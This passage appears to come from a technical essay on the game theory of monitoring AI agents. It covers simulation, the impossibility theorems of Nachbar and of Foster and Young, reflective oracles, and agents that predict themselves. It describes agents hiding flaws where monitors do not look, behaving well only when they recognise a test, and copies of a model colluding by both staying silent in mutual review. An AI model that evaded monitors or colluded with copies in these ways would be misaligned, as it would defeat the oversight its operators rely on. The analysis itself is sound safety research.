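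Reruns can also correct a monitor's false beliefs about how the agent would act in situations that have never arisen, such as having the passwords to a live service, provided that the agent behaves in a rerun as it would in reality. That assumption may not hold. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluations have to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. If an agent behaves well only because it has recognized a test, even a thousand reruns will let the monitor predict only how it behaves in tests.

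Finally, the monitor may have more computation available than the agent. It can then be like Lewis and Richardson's successful predictor, which finishes its simulation while the other side can't. It can also use the extra computation to judge the agent's work. A chess program given ten times as much computing time will find many of the errors made by a copy of itself. The drawback is that whoever runs the monitor has to pay for the extra computation on every task.

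### Games in which one player can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the value of simulation in games where one player, the simulator, can give up an amount *c* of its payoff to learn exactly what the other player is about to do, including the result of any coin toss used to decide. The simulator then plays a best response. The other player cannot react to having been simulated.

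One of their results concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose the simulator gets *v* and the other player gets −*v* in a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Then, for every cost *c*, the simulator gets at least *v* and the other player at most −*v* in every Nash equilibrium of the game with simulation.

Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes the audit game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. In the original units, a monitor that cannot simulate gets 1/2. If it can simulate, and doing so reduces its payoff by *c* < 1/2, it always simulates in equilibrium, finds every flaw, and gets 1 − *c*. Simulation is worth more when there are more places to hide a flaw. With 100 files and *c* = 0.2, the monitor gets 0.01 without simulation and 0.8 with it.

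All of this depends on the monitor learning the result of the agent's coin toss. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) prove that if a simulator learns only the other player's probabilities, every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium. If the agent tosses a private coin, simulation would tell the monitor only that the odds are even, which it already expected. It therefore has no reason to simulate and goes back to finding half the flaws. A saved state is far more useful to the monitor in this game if it includes the agent's source of randomness.

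A monitor and an agent can often both gain from honest work, so their relationship is often not zero-sum. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it cheats, the company takes all $150,000 of savings and profit. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to cheat and turns the offer down. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the AI cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

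If simulation gets cheaper, the AI cheats less often, but Alice doesn't check more often. She has to check just often enough to leave the company indifferent between honesty and cheating, and that rate doesn't depend on what a check costs her. The rate of cheating equals the cost of a simulation divided by $100,000, so at a cost of $1,000 the AI would cheat 1% of the time.

This good outcome also disappears if Alice can learn only the AI's probabilities. In the version that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use, the company can submit an AI that is honest about 83% of the time, just often enough to make trusting it worthwhile. If Alice paid to find this out, she would trust the AI, but she would not expect to earn back the cost of looking. So she doesn't look, and turns the offer down as before. The same problem arises in all games where the simulated player sees the other's move before making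 its own (and never picks a reply when another would be better for both). Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, learning only the probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the original ones.

Simulation can even make both sides worse off. The 2023 paper describes two business partners, one of whom keeps the profits in a password-protected account. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would refuse to go into business, and neither would profit.

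In these models, only one player can simulate the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), both players watch simulations of their own encounter, in which the simulated players watch further simulations. Each attempt to start a simulation has a small chance of failing, say 1%, which keeps the chain finite. A player who has just watched a simulation can't tell whether it is in one itself. The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the original game forever. Repetition makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gives neither side an advantage in the audit game, where the monitor again finds half the flaws.

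## The impossibility theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young

A monitor that cannot simulate its agent has to learn from the agent's past behaviour, and it can do so only if its prior does not rule out the agent's real strategy. Nachbar proved in the 1990s that, in games like the audit game, trying to ensure this by starting with a long and varied list of candidate strategies is self-defeating when both players do it, because a player's best strategy given its own list is missing from the other player's list. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), first circulated as a discussion paper in 2003, gives a simpler and more general version of the theorem.

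### Four reasonable conditions

The monitor and the agent each have a list of the strategies they consider possible for the other. Both lists may be infinite. Nachbar considers four conditions that the lists might meet.

Learnability means that if each player uses a strategy from the other's list, both learn to predict what happens, at least in the weak sense that large errors may continue but become rare. If the strategies on a list can be numbered one by one, giving each a positive weight is enough for learnability.

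Caution and symmetry, which count as one condition, require the lists to include simple variations. If the agent's list contains a deterministic strategy for the monitor, the monitor's list must contain an agent strategy that does the same calculation and translates the result by a fixed rule, such as "take the other file". The same holds with the roles reversed. This condition is the theorem's version of equal capability, because each player must allow that the other can do any calculation it might do itself.

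Under purity, if a list contains a randomising strategy, it must also contain a deterministic one that chooses only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability. If the randomising strategy is a fair coin toss between A and B, "always A" meets this condition.

Consistency requires that each player have a best reply to its own beliefs, or replies arbitrarily close to the best, on the list that the other player holds. The reply must stay good after every history that the player considers possible. Without consistency, a rational player will use a strategy that is not on the other's list.

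Nachbar's theorem is that in a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet all four conditions.

Nachbar illustrates the conflict with the list the monitor had in the first example of Bayesian learning: always A, always B, and a fair coin. Suppose both players give some weight to all three strategies. The list is learnable and meets the conditions of caution, symmetry and purity. But none of the three is a best reply to such beliefs, because none of them changes with what the player learns. One best reply for the monitor is to check either file in the first round and then keep checking whichever file contained the first flaw. One for the agent is to see which file the monitor checks first and use the other from then on. If both do this, their choices in the first round determine all their later ones.

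| Monitor checks first | Agent uses first | Monitor checks from then on | Agent uses from then on | Winner of every later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | B | agent |
| A | B | B | B | monitor |
| B | A | A | A | monitor |
| B | B | B | A | agent |

The player that loses the first round wins every later one. The other player has then seen its opponent use both files, so only the coin toss remains on its list. Every choice is equally good against a coin toss, so it has no reason to change. A monitor in this position would forecast even odds forever, even though the agent keeps using the same file.

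Longer lists have the same problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Belief Learning*, if each player believes the other remembers at most *k* rounds, a best reply requires remembering more than *k*. Nachbar shows that if the lists contain every deterministic strategy that a computer program can carry out, no program can carry out a best reply, or even a close approximation to one.

Lists satisfy learnability and consistency if they contain only a pair of equilibrium strategies, here two fair coin tosses. But if the monitor gave even a little weight to "always A", a long enough run of flaws in A would make it stop tossing the coin. So the coin toss remains a best reply only if the monitor rules out such strategies from the start, and the agent has to do the same.

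### The evil twin

The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. The evil twin of a deterministic monitor strategy is an agent strategy that does the same calculation and puts the flaw in the file the monitor won't check. Suppose the monitor's strategy is on the agent's list. Caution and symmetry then imply that its twin is on the monitor's list. Learnability implies that a monitor facing the twin would come to predict it, and would then be nearly certain that its own strategy would keep missing flaws. Since the monitor could find half of them by tossing a coin, its strategy was not a best reply to its beliefs.

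This argument requires only that the monitor could learn to predict the twin if they met, whether or not they ever do. A monitor that plays a deterministic best reply must therefore give the one strategy that would exploit it so little probability that it could not learn to predict that strategy.

Randomising does not help. If a randomising strategy is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy that chooses only among the actions it might take. The purity condition requires the list to include one of these deterministic strategies. The twin argument has already shown that this strategy is not a best reply, so the randomising strategy is not one either.

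The conflict remains if players only come close to optimising, but they may have to come very close. Let δ be the value of each round relative to the one before, and ξ the minimum probability in the purity condition. Nachbar shows that if a randomising strategy loses at most ε over the whole future, the deterministic one that resembles it loses at most ε/((1 − δ)ξ). In the audit game, a monitor that has learned to predict the twin expects to lose half a win per round compared with tossing a coin, or 0.5/(1 − δ) in total, so the proof holds for any ε below 0.5 × ξ. For a coin toss ξ can be almost 1/2, so the limit is about a quarter of a win. With δ = 0.99, the whole future is worth up to 100 wins, and the proof does not cover a monitor that randomises and falls 0.25% short of that total. For deterministic strategies the margin is 50 wins. The true margins may be larger than the ones this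 proof gives.

### Which games the theorem covers

However patient the players are, the theorem covers games in which each player can gain from being unpredictable. To make this precise, Nachbar compares two payoffs for each player. The first is the most the player can guarantee itself with a fixed action. The second is what the player gets if its opponent randomizes to hurt it as much as possible and it plays its best reply to the opponent's probabilities. The theorem applies if the first payoff is smaller than the second for both players. In the audit game, the payoffs are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify.

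If the players are impatient enough, the theorem requires only that neither has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. A monitor that loses nothing by checking both files has such an action, which is to check both, so it doesn't need to forecast what the agent will do.

Many real monitors are somewhere in between. In the earlier example, a check lowered the monitor's payoff by 0.2 and a missed violation lowered it by 1. Suppose also that the agent gains 1 from an unchecked violation and loses 1 if the monitor catches it. The monitor can guarantee itself −0.2 by always checking, and this is also the lowest payoff a hostile agent can hold it to. Because the two payoffs are equal, the theorem for players of any patience does not apply. The theorem for impatient players does apply, since skipping a check is better when the agent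 complies and checking is therefore not weakly dominant. But its proof requires each round to count for less than a sixth as much as the one before, which is unlikely for a monitor in long-term use. The theorem does not settle what happens with more patient players, although Nachbar knew of no game of this in-between kind in which all four conditions hold.

### Private payoffs

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether more lopsided beliefs might work. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) doesn't restrict the players' beliefs or how they learn, but assumes that neither player knows exactly what the other wants.

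Foster and Young start with a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions, as in the audit game. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range of width λ. Both players know the range, but each learns only its own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever. Each forecasts the other's actions using only what it has seen the other do, and chooses the actions that are exactly best given those forecasts. Foster and Young prove that if λ is small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, even in the weak sense, and play never comes close to an equilibrium.

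The reason is easiest to see when the players care only about the current round. Suppose catching a flaw is worth 1.03 to the monitor in file A and 0.98 in file B. The monitor is indifferent between the files only if its forecast for A is exactly 0.98/2.01, or about 48.8%. In any given round, the monitor could have seen only finitely many histories, and each leads to one forecast. If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the chance that one of those forecasts makes the monitor exactly indifferent is zero. So the monitor always strictly prefers one file and checks it, and the agent likewise always strictly prefers one and uses it.

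So neither player randomises, and one of them loses each round. If the monitor checks A and the flaw is in B, it must have given A a probability of about 1/2 or more when the real probability was zero. If the monitor catches the flaw, the agent must have made the same kind of mistake about the monitor. One of the two forecasts is therefore wrong by about 1/2 or more in every round, so the two players' average errors cannot both shrink to zero.

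The argument is harder for players who care about the future, because they might settle into predictable patterns without randomising. Foster and Young rule this out by supposing that both players forecast well over a long stretch. Each could roughly break even by tossing a coin, and because the game is almost zero-sum, neither can expect to do much better. But if one player's next move were nearly certain, the other would predict it and could do much better. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, so each is indifferent between choosing one file the whole time and choosing the other. If a player's payoffs for one file rise together while the rest stay fixed, this indifference is exact at one level at most, and a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting that level.

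Foster and Young also extend the result to other games. If the random amounts come from a normal distribution, they can be any size, so they may turn almost any game into one that resembles the audit game. Rational players then have a positive probability of failing to learn in every finite game, though that probability may be tiny.

For a monitor, the unknown payoffs are the agent's goals. A company may know that an agent would gain from hiding a flaw but not whether it slightly prefers one file over another. In the audit game, that slight preference can decide which file the agent uses when its forecast is close to even odds.

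The monitor may still be right about the averages. Foster and Young point out that under a rule called fictitious play, in which each player uses the frequencies of the other's past choices as its forecast, long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. The monitor would correctly believe that half the flaws are in A and still be wrong about every round. *Belief Learning* describes a related case in which each player's choices are fully determined by its payoffs but look random to anyone who does not know them. The monitor's forecast of even odds is then good, judged by what it could have known. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes this view, arguing that when players have private information, we should expect an equilibrium of their beliefs, not of their true strategies. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the monitor is irrational, but it doesn't help the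 monitor catch more flaws.

### Finite payoffs and imperfect optimisers

Young names two ways the result can fail. One is that the unknown payoffs come from a finite or countable set. The players can then tailor their forecasts to the possible payoffs and avoid giving zero probability to anything that might happen.

This matters for AI systems because computers store numbers with finite precision. Suppose four 32-bit numbers describe an agent's payoffs and determine its strategy. The monitor could list one strategy for each of the 2¹²⁸ combinations and give them equal weight. By the bound on total error for a prior with a grain of truth, its total KL divergence would be at most 88.7 nats, and it could expect to miss by more than 0.1 in at most 8,872 rounds. The monitor would learn slowly, but the difficulty is in writing the list, because what an agent does with given payoffs depends on what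 it believes about the monitor. The monitor therefore cannot work out the entries without already knowing a good deal about the agent's beliefs.

The result can also fail if the players do not optimise exactly. Suppose each side's odds of choosing a file double for every 0.07 of extra reward it expects there. With monitor payoffs of 1.03 and 0.98, and an agent that gains 1 from any flaw the monitor misses, both sides can now forecast each other correctly. The agent uses A 48.8% of the time and the monitor checks A 50.2% of the time. Each responds sensibly to the other's real probabilities, and small changes in the payoffs would shift these numbers only slightly.

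Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, proved a general result about players of this kind, who choose approximately best actions and always give every action some small probability. For any desired accuracy, there are priors with which such players learn to predict each other that accurately in every finite repeated game, provided their departures from exact optimisation are small enough. They do not need to know each other's payoffs. Noguchi concludes that Foster and Young's theorem depends crucially on exact optimisation. This seems right, but the positive result requires all the players to start with priors constructed for the purpose, which is a demanding condition. It does not show that a monitor could learn to predict an agent that was trained separately and reasons in some other way.

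Young considers uncertainty about payoffs a more important premise than perfect rationality. Hardly anyone knows an opponent's payoffs precisely, and there is little evidence that anyone optimises exactly. Perfect rationality may be even less realistic as a premise for AI monitoring, because language models usually sample their outputs at random, so a model that slightly prefers file A may still choose B fairly often. But a model can also give one option nearly all the probability when the difference in expected reward is tiny. It would then behave much like Foster and Young's rational player, even though its payoffs have finite precision.

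### Learning only what a sensible agent would do

Nachbar's learnability condition covers every strategy on the lists, including some that no sensible opponent would use. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that a theory of rational learning can require less, because it is enough for the players to learn to predict the play that their own near-best strategies produce.

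The difference matters when the monitor and the agent want the same thing. Suppose an agent reports each risky change in one of two logs, and the monitor has time to read only one. Both get 1 if the monitor reads the log with the report, and 0 otherwise. Nachbar's theorem covers this game because a monitor that always reads the same log might find no reports, while one that picks a log at random would find half of them on average. The evil twin of "always read log A" is "always report in log B", but an agent that plays this against the monitor also gets 0. Two players that predicted each other correctly and acted on their predictions would not keep choosing different logs, so the monitor loses nothing by being unable to learn such a path.

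Norman shows that under the weaker condition, players can both learn and play near-best strategies in coordination games like this one. In one example, the list contains every strategy that depends on no more than a certain number of past rounds, and each player starts with a uniform prior over the list. If that limit is high enough and the players know it, their strategies eventually come close to an equilibrium.

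This change does not help in the audit game, where the strategy that exploits the monitor is also the agent's best reply. Norman calls such a strategy an evil genius instead of an evil twin. Norman proves that the conflict remains in such games if the players are impatient enough. It also remains, however patient the players are, if all their near-best strategies give every action positive probability after every history. Neither Norman's impossibility result nor Nachbar's result for patient players covers the inspection example, with its cost of 0.2 per check, but Norman's positive examples do not include it either.

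*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies this line of work to agents built on language models. It proves that these agents converge to an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, but the proof excludes the class of games that includes the audit game. The result covers much ordinary oversight, in which the agent makes honest mistakes, but not oversight of an agent that wants the monitor to look in the wrong place.

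### Monitors that are programs

Nachbar's theorem applies even to a real monitor, which has a finite number of parameters and no explicit list of strategies. *Belief Learning* explains that any rule that turns histories into forecasts is equivalent to a Bayesian belief, and usually to many different ones. Nachbar's result covers all of them, so no description of the beliefs behind a neural network's forecasts can meet all four conditions in a game like the audit game.

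Nachbar also shows that no program can compute a belief that gives weight to every computable strategy, so a monitor's hypotheses always leave out some possible agents. The monitor can still act on the beliefs it has, because a program can compute a nearly best reply to any computable belief. But if the monitor and the agent have similar hypotheses, and these meet the conditions of learnability, caution, symmetry and purity, then at least one of them will reply with a strategy that the other's hypotheses leave out.

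Nachbar considers whether limited reasoning might accidentally solve the problem by making players overlook exactly the right strategies. It could, but which strategies those are depends on the game, and there is no obvious reason why a player's limitations would make it overlook them. A designer could choose the omissions deliberately, for instance by training a monitor on one particular agent, but the monitor would then depend on that agent not changing. *fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests a different approach, in which a player's hypotheses describe only part of the other's behaviour and leave the rest unspecified.

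Nachbar's theorem shows that broad hypotheses and rational choices don't guarantee that equal players will predict each other, but none of this proves that a given monitor will fail. *Belief Learning* notes that variants of fictitious play converge to equilibrium in many games even though they violate consistency, because a player can have a wrong model of its opponent and still end up with accurate forecasts.

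A player that is more capable than its opponent can sometimes learn to predict it. Nachbar considers a game in which one player's strategies are those of machines with a fixed, finite memory, while the other can use any computable strategy. The conditions still cannot all hold, but they fail for the weaker player. The stronger player can assign positive probability to every finite-memory machine and compute a nearly best reply, so as a monitor it would learn to predict any agent limited in this way. The weaker player has no nearly best reply within its own limits. The stronger player's advantage depends on the difference between the two classes of strategies, so a monitor watching a copy of itself would not have it.

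## Reflective oracles and what their solution assumes

Despite the impossibility theorems, two equally powerful players can learn to predict each other if both can consult the same reflective oracle. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced this hypothetical device in 2015. A year later, Leike and colleagues used it to construct a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members.

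### Questions a program can ask about itself

A query to the oracle has three parts: a program *T*, an input *x* and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. The program outputs 0 or 1, may toss coins, and may itself consult the oracle. The question is whether *T* outputs 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*.

A consistency rule requires the oracle to answer yes if the probability of a 1 is greater than *p*, and no if the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − *p*. Otherwise it may give either answer or choose at random.

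This freedom matters when the probability of a 1 is exactly *p* or when the program sometimes runs forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 20%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and never finishes with probability 30%. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 20% and no for thresholds above 50%, but it can answer either way in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule that makes the oracle choose a single cutoff in that range, say 35%. The oracle then treats the program as one that always finishes, outputting 1 with probability 35% and 0 with probability 65%.

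A program can have access to its own code, so it can ask the oracle about itself. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If 1 − *a* were above 1/2, the rule would require the oracle to always answer yes, so the program would never output 1, a contradiction. If 1 − *a* were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1, also a contradiction. So *a* must be 1/2. The oracle tosses a fair coin, which the rule allows because the program's probability of outputting 1 then exactly equals the threshold. With a threshold of 30%, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time.

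The contrary agent in the audit game does much the same thing when it works out the monitor's forecast and contradicts it. If both must use the oracle to make their predictions, the agent can no longer be sure of contradicting the forecast. The monitor's forecast of even odds is then correct, but it doesn't help the monitor choose a file.

A program can also use the oracle to estimate the probability that another program outputs 1. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide. The first program never runs the second, so two programs can do this to each other without starting an endless chain of simulations.

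### Building the class

The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes all ordinary computable strategies, because a program doesn't have to consult the oracle. To solve the grain of truth problem, the class must also include a mixture over all its strategies and the best replies to that mixture.

The mixture is difficult to construct without an oracle. It is easy to list all programs, but no algorithm can remove the ones that run forever on some histories, and those programs don't define proper strategies. The oracle fills in their missing probabilities, so every program on the list defines a strategy and can have a positive weight. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains a strategy that dominates all the others. This means that for each strategy in the class there is a constant *c* above zero such that the dominant strategy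 gives every history at least *c* times the probability that the other strategy gives it. A player that uses the dominant strategy as its forecast therefore has a grain of truth for every opponent in the class.

Best replies have a problem with ties. Let *V*(A) and *V*(B) be the monitor's expected rewards from checking each file, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program can estimate both as precisely as it likes, but if they are exactly equal, no finite precision will reveal this. A program that waits for a clear difference would wait forever. The solution is to write a program that outputs 1 with probability

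(*V*(A) − *V*(B) + 1) / 2

and ask the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. If *V*(A) is 0.6 and *V*(B) is 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the monitor checks A. In a tie the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, which costs the monitor nothing because both files are equally good.

These random answers make the audit game work, because two players who never randomise cannot both predict each other in it. With the oracle, players randomise when they are indifferent, without being told to.

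The best reply to the dominant strategy is therefore in the class, so two players who reason this way can learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to any repeated game whose payoffs are computable and known to the players. As in the original theorem, play comes to resemble that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

The 2016 paper stated that this result follows immediately from its construction. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, say the paper did not fully prove the result or state it quite correctly. They supplied the proof and dropped the claim that each player has to know that the others are Bayesian.

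### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

By Nachbar's theorem, no beliefs can meet four conditions at once in games like the audit game. This class meets three of them but violates purity, which requires that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one might take.

Wyeth and colleagues show this with a "contrary" strategy that has no such counterpart. It uses a numbered list of all the programs that can consult the oracle. In round *t*, it asks the oracle which file program *t* is more likely to choose, then chooses the other one. Each deterministic strategy in the class has a program on the list that carries it out, so the contrary strategy is certain to choose a different file from it in at least one round. If the program is number 500, this happens in round 500.

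Nachbar's proof used purity to replace a randomising best reply with a deterministic one, which an evil twin could then exploit. Here the deterministic reply may not be in the class. A deterministic best reply always exists, but usually no program can carry it out, even with the oracle's help. For example, a player following the rule "check A in a tie" has to recognise an exact tie, which these programs can't do.

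Foster and Young's theorem does not apply here, for a different reason. They drew each player's payoffs from a continuous range. Only countably many programs exist, so almost none of the numbers in that range can be computed, and a player in this class can't have payoffs like that. Wyeth and colleagues add that the theorem's argument would not work anyway. The monitor's mixture includes programs that sometimes run forever, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. This can shift the forecast enough to make the two files exactly equal in value, which almost never happens with Foster and Young's players.

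The construction doesn't contradict the theorems, because it drops a premise of each. Dropping continuous payoffs is reasonable for a computer. The exact tie is harder to accept for a real monitor, because the final adjustment to the monitor's forecast comes from the oracle rather than from the agent's observed behavior.

### Games with unknown rules

So far the players have known the game. If they also have to learn how their actions lead to rewards, plain Bayesian players can fail, even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in the audit game. The monitor repeatedly checks A, A, B, and the agent always puts the flaw in A, so the monitor wins two thirds of the rounds and the agent wins one third. Either player could win every round if the other kept to its pattern. The monitor could always check A, or the agent could put the flaw in whichever file the monitor is about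 to skip.

Neither agent departs from the routine, because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure leads to a reward of zero forever. If an agent believes this with probability 99%, it expects a departure to earn at most 0.01 per round on average, much less than the 1/3 it already gets. The agents therefore never test the belief. Players who know the payoffs cannot hold such a belief.

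Thompson sampling avoids the problem. The player draws one hypothesis at random, using its current weights as the probabilities, and acts for a stretch of rounds as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its weights and draws again. Each stretch lasts until the rounds after it count for no more than a chosen share of the total future reward. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, a share of one half gives stretches of 69 rounds, and a share of 1% gives 459. The share has to shrink towards zero over time, so the stretches get longer. A player with a dogmatic prior will eventually draw a hypothesis under which leaving the routine is safe, and will then find out whether it is.

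Leike and colleagues prove that if all players in any computable game use Thompson sampling over this class, then for every epsilon above zero, the probability that a given player's strategy is within epsilon of a best reply tends to 1. The players don't have to know the rules at the start, or even that other players exist.

The method can make a monitor miss violations. The earlier monitor keeps checking a harmless agent because it is 99% sure that the agent would violate if unchecked. With Thompson sampling, it would act on the harmless hypothesis in about one stretch out of a hundred, stop checking, and discover its mistake. But if the agent were harmful, the monitor would leave it unchecked until the end of that stretch and could let 69 violations through.

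The guarantee also compares a player with the best it can still do from its present position. If an unchecked agent deletes the only copy of a company's data, the monitor may still count as playing a near-best reply afterwards, because no strategy could bring the data back. Leike and colleagues also note that players typically don't learn what the others would do in situations that never arise. The result is therefore of very little use to a monitor for rare and irreversible violations.

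### Agents that predict themselves

A player in these models learns about its opponent only from what it observes, not from its own choices, even if the opponent is an exact copy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025), agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", which contains the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent therefore updates its beliefs on what it does as well as on what it sees. If it thinks the other player is probably a copy of itself, its own choice of file A is evidence that the other player will choose A too.

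They call such links functional similarities. The degree of functional similarity in a universe is

ln( *w*(policy and surroundings together) / (*w*(policy) × *w*(surroundings)) ),

where *w* is the prior weight. It is zero if the agent treats its own policy and its surroundings as independent, and positive if it considers them more likely together than separately.

Such a link can make learning faster. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely policies, and a monitor's surroundings consist of one other agent. If the monitor treats its own policy and the other agent's as independent, the true pair has a weight of one in a million, which limits the monitor's total prediction error to 13.8 nats. If it instead gives probability 1/2 to the other agent being a copy of itself, the true pair has a weight of about 1 in 2,000 when the agent is a copy, and the limit falls to 7.6 nats. When the agent is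 not a copy, the limit rises only to 14.5 nats.

These are upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that the actual error may be no lower with the link than without it. They prove that the link never raises the average error, if the average uses the agent's own prior. That is reassuring only as far as the prior is sensible. They also argue that a sensible prior should include such links. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to the universe with identical agents.

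The grain of truth problem returns here because the agent's hypotheses must now include universes that contain the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles, and also with a predictor they devised, whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the predictor itself.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent can act differently when its forecast is linked to its own choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3 while the other gets 0. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But the copy runs the same program in the same situation, so it will presumably make the same choice. In that case, the agent will get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

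Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and one player's choice does not cause the other's, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken, which here is cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential approach, partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and can't easily separate causes from evidence.

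The agent can cooperate without being certain that it faces a copy. Let β be its probability that the other player is a copy, and suppose that otherwise the two choose independently. If the agent cooperates instead of defecting, its probability that the other player cooperates goes up by β. The agent's payoff is 2 higher if the other player cooperates than if the other player defects, and 1 lower if the agent itself cooperates. So it cooperates if 2β is greater than 1, that is, if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

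Meulemans and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which two identical agents start out unsure whether they are copies and care only about the current round. Because they are identical, they always make the same choice, and each match raises β. Suppose β starts at 10%, and an independent player would defect in all of the first *k* rounds with probability 0.01 + 0.99/2ᵏ. After three rounds of mutual defection β is 45%, and after four it is 61%. The agents therefore defect four times and then cooperate forever. If β had started below about 1%, they would have defected forever, because the evidence could never rule out a pair of independent players who always defect.

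Both outcomes are what the paper calls subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the other's, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Agents of this kind converge approximately to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A plain embedded equilibrium also requires all players to use the same rule to judge what would happen if one of them chose differently.

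The subjective version leaves a familiar gap when two copies cooperate. Each believes that if it defected, the other would too, but since neither ever defects, neither finds out whether this is true.

### A monitor that is a copy of its agent

A monitor with the same weights as its agent could benefit from this kind of reasoning. In a situation where the agent has no track record, the monitor could predict the agent's behavior by working out what it would do itself. How well that works for language models is an empirical question. In theory, though, the agent can predict the monitor in the same way.

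The correlated choices are more worrying. Suppose two copies of a model review each other's work, and each knows that its own work contains a flaw. Each starts with 2 points, gains 1 for flagging the other's flaw, and loses 2 if its own flaw is flagged. These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

| | Second copy stays silent | Second copy flags |
|---|---|---|
| First copy stays silent | 2 each | first 0, second 3 |
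| First copy flags | first 3, second 0 | 1 each |

The company expects both players to flag, because each gets 1 more by flagging, whatever the other does. But two copies that reason evidentially, and think it more likely than not that they are copies, will both stay silent, even without exchanging a message. The company's oversight then fails because the two players cooperate.

The company could raise the bonus, but such a reviewer flags only if the bonus is greater than β times the penalty. With β at 90% and a penalty of 2, the bonus has to be more than 1.8, whereas any positive bonus is enough for a reviewer that reasons causally. The company could instead use a monitor whose work the agent never reviews. The agent then can't penalize the monitor, so a small bonus is enough, provided that the agent's reward doesn't affect the monitor's choice for some other reason.

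In the audit game, correlation between the copies' choices could help either side. If both copies tend to pick file A when they have no reason to prefer either file, the monitor will find more than half the flaws. But each copy knows its role, and the same program could tend to pick A as a monitor and B as an agent, in which case the monitor would find fewer than half. The monitor could remove the correlation by choosing with a coin toss hidden from the agent.

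Many AI agents will share the same underlying model, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that awareness of this functional similarity could help the agents coordinate with very little communication. That would be useful for agents that work together, but it is a reason to be careful about using one to monitor another. The theory describes idealised agents, so it can't show that any current model reasons this way.

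### Sharing an oracle

Many different reflective oracles satisfy the consistency rule. They can differ in how they break ties and how they complete programs that run forever. The results for equal players require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it.

If the monitor and the agent had different oracles, each could still learn to predict any ordinary computable strategy, because the class defined by any oracle includes all of these. But the agent's best reply depends on its own oracle's answers, so that reply may be missing from the monitor's class. A monitor with an oracle could reliably learn to predict an agent without one, although the two would not be equally capable, since the monitor could do things the agent can't.

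Wyeth and colleagues mention a few settings where a shared oracle might be reasonable. One is self-prediction, where a single agent uses the same oracle to model itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest cooperative or partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. Two copies of a language model give the same answer to the same question because they share weights, but a network's answers about itself don't generally obey the consistency rule. The systems they suggest are also at least partly cooperative, whereas a monitor most needs an accurate model of its agent when the two are in conflict.

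### Approximating an oracle

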